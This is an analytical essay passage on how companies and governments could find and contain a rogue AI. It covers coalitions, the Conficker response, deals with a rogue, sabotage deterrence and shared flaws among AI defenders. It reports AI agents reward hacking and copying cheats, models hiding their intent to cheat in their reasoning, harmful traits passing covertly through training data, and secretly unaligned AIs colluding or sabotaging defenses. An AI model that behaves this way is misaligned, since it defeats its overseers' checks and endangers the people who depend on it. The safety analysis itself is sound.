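The state of Qin did this in ancient China. Between 230 and 221 BC it conquered its six main rivals one after another. The last, Qi, had stayed out of the fighting while the other five fell. According to the historian Sima Qian, Qin had bribed Qi's chief minister.

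Napoleon also divided his opponents. *Balancing, Stability, and War* argues that the other European powers didn't balance against him until 1813. Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia had each fought France before then, but never all at once. In 1805 Prussia stayed neutral while Napoleon defeated the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz, and he then gave it Hanover, a German territory that belonged to the British king. When Prussia learned the next year that he had offered to return Hanover to Britain, it went to war and lost most of its army within weeks. All four finally fought him together in 1813 and forced him to give up his throne in 1814.

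Some scholars count the earlier coalitions as balancing. Even if they are right, those coalitions failed.

Countries seem more tolerant of a powerful state that trades than of one that seizes land. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) found that over the last five centuries, countries often formed coalitions against dominant powers within Europe. They formed them much less often against the leading sea power, which was usually more interested in markets than in territory. When sea power was more concentrated, they were more likely to ally with the leader than against it. A rogue AI that looked like a useful business might therefore meet less resistance than one that attacked.

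But most late rogues would be tiny, unlike Qin and Napoleon's France, which were great powers. A company with 10 percent of the world's computing would need no allies to defeat a rogue with 0.0002 percent, if it could find the rogue and had the authority to act. The incumbents would need a coalition mainly to search many networks and countries at once, or to fight a rogue that had already grown large.

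### Rivals against a computer worm

In November 2008 Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another), began infecting Windows machines that lacked a recent patch. It eventually spread to millions. Early versions checked 250 new web addresses every day for instructions from the worm's unknown author, who could give orders to a huge number of computers by registering just one of those addresses.

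The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how Microsoft, competing security companies, academics and the firms that manage domains such as .com worked together against the Conficker worm. They worked out which addresses the worm would use and registered or blocked them before its author could register them. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, waived its fees. The organizers had worried about getting China's help, but its registry quickly agreed to block the Chinese addresses.

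The author then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, spread across the domains of more than 100 countries. The group had less than three weeks to organize a response, and the great majority of the countries' registries cooperated. Little happened when the new version began using those addresses on April 1, 2009.

According to The Rendon Group, the effort largely kept the author from controlling the infected machines. But in March volunteers missed two or three addresses, which let some machines upgrade to the new version. Those machines could also pass updates directly to each other, and in April somebody used this to install fake security software on them. When the study was finished in 2010, at least five million machines were still infected and nobody had identified the author.

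The study relied on interviews with 15 of the group's members, who may have judged their own work too favorably. The author may never have planned a major attack. Still, this is good evidence that competitors can cooperate on a large scale when they share a threat that none of them can profit from.

The group partly solved the problem of sharing data by storing it at Georgia Tech, a university its members accepted as neutral, and controlling who could see it. But China kept its own data, and attempts to share data between China and the United States caused conflict. Members also complained that they gave the US government information and got little back.

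### Could AI make cooperation easier?

Many of the people fighting Conficker were volunteers with other jobs, and some burned out. AI systems could check addresses day and night and negotiate much faster than people. If the owners of a hundred networks told their AI systems in advance what they could offer, those systems might agree on a joint response within minutes.

They could also share data with less risk. A cryptographic method called private set intersection lets two companies find the suspicious customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. In the $6 billion case, the companies fight separately if exposing their data would cost each $5 billion. If a better method cut that cost to $1 billion, both would gain by working together.

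AI could make promises more reliable too. Suppose A and B each let a simple program decide whether to pay, and each program can read the other's code. They could use a program that pays only if the other program is identical to it. If both companies use it, both pay. Neither can save money by switching programs, because the other company's program would then refuse to pay. The companies would still have to make sure that the programs they had read were the ones controlling the money. A promise made by a large AI model would be much harder to verify, because nobody can reliably predict a model's behavior by inspecting its weights.

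But AI systems that can bind themselves to promises can also bind themselves to threats. Suppose A's AI commits to attacking B's network unless B hands over its data, and B's AI has already committed to never giving in. They will then fight even if both owners would have preferred a compromise. Speed makes such mistakes harder to correct. In May 2010 automated trading helped drive American share prices sharply down and back up within about half an hour. Stock exchanges now pause trading when prices fall too fast. Rival AI systems could similarly pause before retaliating against each other, as long as the pauses didn't also stop them from fighting the rogue.

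The AI systems could also cooperate too well. If some of them were unaligned, they could use the same methods to conspire against their principals, and systems with similar training might be especially likely to do so. Their owners could test for this by having inspectors pose as another company's AI and propose a plot. Better cooperation doesn't necessarily make a conspiracy easier, because any method that lets AI systems trust each other may also help people check on them.

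### Making a deal with the rogue

Unlike the Conficker worm, a rogue AI could bargain. In return for chips and a place to hide, it might offer to help one of the incumbents against the others, as Cortés offered to help Tlaxcala against the Aztecs.

Suppose the rogue offers company A technology worth $30 billion in exchange for shelter. Sheltering it creates a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would cost the world $5 trillion, which is an expected loss of $50 billion. If A would suffer a tenth of that damage, its expected loss is only $5 billion, so it gains $25 billion on average while everybody else loses $45 billion. A's AI might warn its owners about the danger, but if they accept the deal anyway, an obedient AI may help them carry it out.

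Could either side trust the other to keep such a bargain? In the 2025 discussion that Kokotajlo started, readers argued about a related question, whether unaligned AIs would unite against people. Lukas Finnveden expected that several unaligned superintelligences would overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils if there were no aligned one. A commenter called GideonF suggested that one of them might do better by siding with people. If three AIs shared everything equally, each would get a third, but people could offer one of them 80 percent for defeating the other two.

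Thane Ruthenis replied that people couldn't verify or enforce such a deal, so the AI would betray them as soon as it no longer needed them. Ruthenis added that if they asked it for tools to check that it was keeping its word, it would give them tools with hidden flaws. Finnveden agreed with GideonF that the AI systems wouldn't necessarily side with each other, but doubted that humanity would credibly offer that much.

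Ruthenis's argument is convincing for people who have no trustworthy AI of similar ability. It is weaker for incumbent companies, whose own AI could examine whatever the rogue gave them. A late rogue would also have more reason to fear betrayal than an incumbent would, because the incumbent could report the rogue after receiving its technology and still keep the technology.

The two sides could still make a deal by trading in installments. The company might provide chips for a week in return for one useful secret, then repeat the trade the next week. Each side would have a reason to keep its word as long as it wanted the next installment, even if nobody could enforce the agreement. But the rogue could keep growing in the meantime, and it might stop cooperating once it no longer needed the company's chips.

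The other incumbents can try to outbid the rogue. In the example, A would turn it in for a reward of slightly more than $25 billion. The others would otherwise lose $45 billion on average, so they would gain by paying the reward, but they would again have to agree on who pays. They could also cut off chips and credit to any company caught sheltering a rogue. A reward works only if someone has information and is willing to share it. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of Conficker's author, who was still free when The Rendon Group reported.

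### Would threats of sabotage help?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a different way for rival governments to restrain each other. If one tries to dominate the world with AI, the others sabotage its project, for example by secretly disrupting the training of its models or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the threat of mutual destruction that deters nuclear war. They think something like it already exists, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

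Deterrence of this kind requires a target with something to lose and a known location. A government with a giant data center has both, while a rogue AI on 10,000 rented chips in several countries may have neither. Instead of relying on sabotage against terrorists and other small groups, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and adding safeguards that detect and prevent misuse. These measures would also hinder a rogue AI that appears later.

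Sabotage would be more useful if a government's own newest model became the rogue. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that one country's loss of control over its AI endangers all the others, which gives other countries a reason to step in. The threat of sabotage could also make governments more careful about what they build. But a rival might not learn about the loss of control until the AI had copied itself elsewhere, and bombing the original data center would then achieve little.

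A rogue could also exploit the system by making one country's AI project look like an attempt at world domination, or by faking an attack from a rival. Suppose two superpowers hold 90 percent of the world's computing power, and each destroys four fifths of the other's. A rogue's share would rise from 0.1 percent of the total before the attacks to about 0.36 percent afterwards. It would still be small, but the two governments best able to find it would be fighting each other.

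Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments make deterrence more stable by stating in advance what would provoke sabotage and by letting rivals see more of what happens in their data centers. The second measure could directly help find a rogue if governments also used it to look for AI that nobody admits to running.

### What governments have agreed so far

At the end of 2026, no major international agreement appears to require countries to help each other find or shut down a rogue AI. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognized that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate on its risks. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement covers what to do about an AI that has already escaped.

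Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of major economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads it in 2027. In September he offered Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims he set out on November 30. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should also benefit the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

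The compact is still a proposal. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. The country's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is due to publish details of possible international standards. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

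Quick incident reports could give other countries an early warning if a developer lost control of an AI. But the four aims mostly concern developers, and a rogue that came later might have no developer willing to admit to it. The aims also don't settle who would pay for the search, who could shut down a rogue in another country, or what would happen to a government that sheltered one. G20 agreements aren't legally binding.

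Kokotajlo would like international control of AGI development, and compares the authority he has in mind to the United Nations Security Council. Noah Weinberger, another participant in the discussion, objected that any of the council's five permanent members can veto its decisions. A government that had made a deal with a rogue AI could use such a veto to protect the AI.

Countries could agree on practical measures without creating a new authority. After Conficker, ICANN began identifying a security contact at every national registry so it would know whom to call next time. Governments and cloud companies could likewise name contacts for rogue AI incidents, choose a neutral place to store shared data, and agree in advance how to split the costs. If the five companies in the earlier example agreed to split the cost of the search equally, each would pay $200 million and gain more than that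 in return.

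## Could one shared flaw disable the defenders together?

Suppose 100 companies each run a defensive AI, and each AI has a 5 percent chance of failing against a new kind of attack. If the failures are independent, about five of the AIs will fail. There is about a 1 percent chance that more than ten will, and practically no chance that all 100 will. If the companies all use the same AI, the average number of failures is still five, but there is a 5 percent chance that every defender fails at once.

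Computer scientists call a population of systems this similar a monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop. A monoculture also saves an attacker money. If a rogue AI has to spend $1 million to find a way past each design, it would spend $10 million to get past ten different designs but only $1 million to get past a hundred copies of the same one. It can also practice in private if it can rent or download the AI that the defenders use.

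### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches for attacks on its customers' Windows computers. The update made Falcon look for a 21st piece of data when it had only 20, so it read the wrong part of memory and crashed. Falcon runs in the innermost part of Windows, where it can catch well-hidden attackers, so Windows crashed too. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

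CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many companies took days to recover because technicians had to repair computers one at a time. Fewer than 1 percent of the world's Windows computers crashed, but the damage was great because many of Falcon's customers ran important services. The best AI defenders would probably protect the same kind of customers.

Computers running macOS or Linux kept working, so variety in operating systems limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1 percent of its customers' machines first and waited an hour, perhaps 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. That precaution works against accidents, but not against a flaw that does nothing until an attacker uses it.

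### How alike are AI systems?

Companies can have good reasons to choose the same AI and still end up worse off. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms will sensibly choose the algorithm, even though they would hire better people on average if neither did. With a shared algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice instead of using an independent ranking.

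Something similar can happen with defense. Suppose two companies warn each other about attacks. Each has its own team that spots 80 percent of them, and could replace it with an AI that spots 90 percent. If both buy the same AI, they miss the same attacks, so together they still spot only 90 percent. Their old teams would together spot 96 percent, provided that each team's misses were independent of the other's.

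*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can be in a hiring market of this kind, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. But mistakes in hiring usually do limited harm, because a firm that misses the best candidate usually gets a decent one.

Buying AI from different companies doesn't make the defenders independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

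Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that use language models to screen résumés and interview their top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some overlap in the rejections is reasonable, because a poor applicant should do badly everywhere. But if AI monitors' judgments overlap this much, an attack that gets past one has a good chance of getting past the others.

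Similarity also makes AI systems less useful for checking each other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67 percent of the time. But the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51 percent to the smaller Qwen model's 41. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found, like Kim and colleagues, that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

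A formula from statistics shows how little a crowd of similar systems adds. If n forecasters are equally good and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts is as useful as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the average correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini at 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a million are worth only 1.3. At 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1 independent forecasters, and a large crowd is worth nearly five.

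Voting may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5 percent of the time. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. This is more encouraging for defenders, because they can investigate whenever any one system raises an alarm, though they will also get more false alarms. If each of 15 systems independently flags 1 percent of harmless events, defenders will have to investigate 14 percent of them.

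Defenders can choose systems that are less alike. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated how different 38 models were by testing how well their answers could be compressed together. The most different pairs still shared more mistakes than expected by chance, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

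These studies used exam questions, forecasts or résumés, and none tested defense against a determined attacker. Real defenders might do better than the results suggest, because they also differ in their networks, tools and instructions, or worse, because a rogue AI would look for the rare attack that all of them miss.

### Traits that pass through training data

AI systems may also become more alike because developers train them on each other's output. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a "teacher" model can pass a trait to a "student" model through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning.

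Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal, actor or politician, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a properly formatted list and trained a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the rest. When a Qwen teacher favored Donald Trump, its student named him as its favorite politician about 78 percent of the time, compared with 0.06 percent for a student trained on numbers from an ordinary Qwen model. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a European model.

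More dangerous traits can spread this way too. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to give harmful answers. Student models that learned from these teachers on harmless prompts became more harmful, even when the student wrote all the text itself and the teacher only scored how likely each piece was. A developer could therefore read every word of the training text and find nothing wrong.

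The effect may be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on, and usually disappeared when they changed the model's standing instructions after training. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) transferred a preference by training all the parameters of a very small model.

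Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student must start as the same model. When teacher and student did, 97 percent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two started with different parameters and read their training data in a different order, only 19 percent of students did, typically by less than one point. A hidden trait should therefore spread most easily among products that a company builds from one base model. If that company supplied AI to most of the world's defenders, many of their systems could share the trait.

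### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can also start out behaving well and go wrong together by copying each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About four fifths of the agents used one OpenAI model. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the program's tests was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, only 7 percent cheated, for example by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

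Other agents worked in teams and could read their teammates' programs and see whether the automatic tests had accepted each one. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then had an AI reviewer decide which programs to accept, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Even so, 34 percent of the agents who saw those cheats went on to cheat.

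In a larger experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbors but no labels, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. This comparison alone doesn't prove that agents copied their neighbors, because seeing honest teammates fail also led some agents to cheat. The team experiments are better evidence of copying because Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

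Warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate in the networks to 12 percent, but they had to come early. In a separate test, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was unlabeled, and 82 percent did if it had already been labeled "accepted."

Vaid also found that cheating could carry over to a new task. Agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, with no teammates' work to read. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 percent cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. The difference mostly disappeared if a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the networks, where no cheat carried an "accepted" label, none of the agents cheated on the second problem.

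One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. A network that mixed such a model with others might therefore contain cheating better than a network of agents that all run on one model and copy each other.

Similar things have happened without a planted cheater. In a case described in The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, an agent working on mathematical proofs discovered that it could redefine a theorem's symbols to make the theorem trivially true. The system automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Some agents reported the cheating, but that didn't stop it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that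 passed exploits to each other on a message board, and apparently none of them reported it. But those agents had probably found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

None of these agents was plotting against people, but copying a shortcut could still ruin a defense. If one agent marks servers as secure without checking them and thousands of others copy it, a rogue AI will find the same opening almost everywhere.

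### Incumbents that only seem aligned

The worst flaw the defenders could share is secret disloyalty to the people they are supposed to serve. In the 2025 discussion that Kokotajlo started, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski raised this possibility in criticizing Buterin's plan for defending the world. The plan relied on technologies such as air filters and secure software, but in the scenario Buterin was discussing, AI would design all of them and the best AI systems would be secretly allied. Demski argued that the AIs could avoid building any defense that would stop a takeover, or build it badly. He doubted that more competition would solve the problem, because even hundreds of AI companies would use similar methods and data.

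Suppose there are ten leading AI systems, and each has a 20 percent chance of being unaligned. If those chances are independent, the chance that most of the ten are unaligned is about 0.6 percent. If all ten systems rely on the same alignment method, and it either works for all of them or fails for all of them, that chance rises to 20 percent.

Davidson answered that the AI's developers could compare its defensive projects with those that human experts would propose. If the AI had left out good ideas, the developers could train it not to hold back, which might also remove its misalignment. Davidson admitted that a company probably wouldn't make this much effort, and that it was unclear how much doing so would help.

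Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what an omission meant. He compared the AI's developers to outsiders who want OpenAI to limit its own power. Finnveden thought a company's staff had far more power over their AI than a few outside critics have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI, but he had been imagining a company with a few worried employees and leaders who trusted the AI.

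Comparing lists can reveal a missing project, but not one that the AI has done badly on purpose. Experts would have to examine the work to find that kind of sabotage. Suppose an AI sabotages 2 of 50 projects, and experts examine 10 at random and recognize sabotage half the time. They would have about a 19 percent chance of catching it. If both repeated this every year, the experts would have about an 88 percent chance of catching it within ten years. The odds would be much worse against an AI clever enough to hide sabotage from any human expert, so the checks should start while AI is still roughly as capable as people.

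Training the AI after catching it in sabotage could also backfire. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which developers penalized models for writing in their reasoning that they intended to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped writing that they intended to. Replacing the model may be safer than training it until the sabotage seems to stop.

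### Depending on AI for protection

Society may have little choice but to trust AI defenders. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence argues that people will need AI to protect them from AI, much as the police need cars to catch criminals who drive. Software developers already need AI to find flaws quickly enough. Auditors may need it to spot fraud, and eventually every army may depend on it completely. If the AI systems running the American and Chinese armies were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to overthrow both governments, even if they had different goals.

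This dependence would also make it harder to recover from a shared flaw. After the CrowdStrike outage, technicians could repair the computers because their skills didn't depend on Falcon. If AI handled both defense and repairs, the same flaw might disable both. Organizations could keep people in practice by occasionally working without AI. A power company that did this one day a month would lose only about 3 percent of what AI normally saves it.

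### How much would variety help?

Suppose each AI design has a 5 percent chance of a fatal flaw. The table shows how the risks change as defenders use more designs. In the last column, one of those five percentage points comes from something all the designs share, such as their training data.

| Number of designs | At least one fails (independent flaws) | All fail (independent flaws) | All fail (with a shared 1 percent risk) |
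|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.00003% | 1.0% |

Adding a second design helps a great deal. After that, defenders gain more from reducing the shared risk, for instance by using different training data or methods, than from adding more designs. In the experiments on gut bacteria, extra species helped mainly by eating food the others left for the pathogen. Extra AI designs likewise help only if they catch attacks that the others miss.

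Using a variety of AIs makes defense weaker in ordinary times. If the best AI stops 99 percent of everyday attacks and the second best stops 97 percent, splitting the work evenly between them lets through twice as many attacks as using the best one alone. Keeping several AI companies at the same level could also make the early systems less safe. Planned Obsolescence points out that a closer race leaves less time for alignment, and that such a balance would be hard to arrange. But if one company's AI got far ahead of all the others, the police and the army might have to rely on that company to protect them from its own AI.

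Each extra design could also turn out to be unaligned. If each design independently has a 5 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one of five is flawed is 23 percent. That added risk is worth taking if the other four can contain a bad system, but not if a single bad system can release a plague before anybody stops it. Defenders can reduce this danger by giving each system only the abilities and access it needs. For example, an AI that monitors a bank's network doesn't need to know how to design a pathogen.
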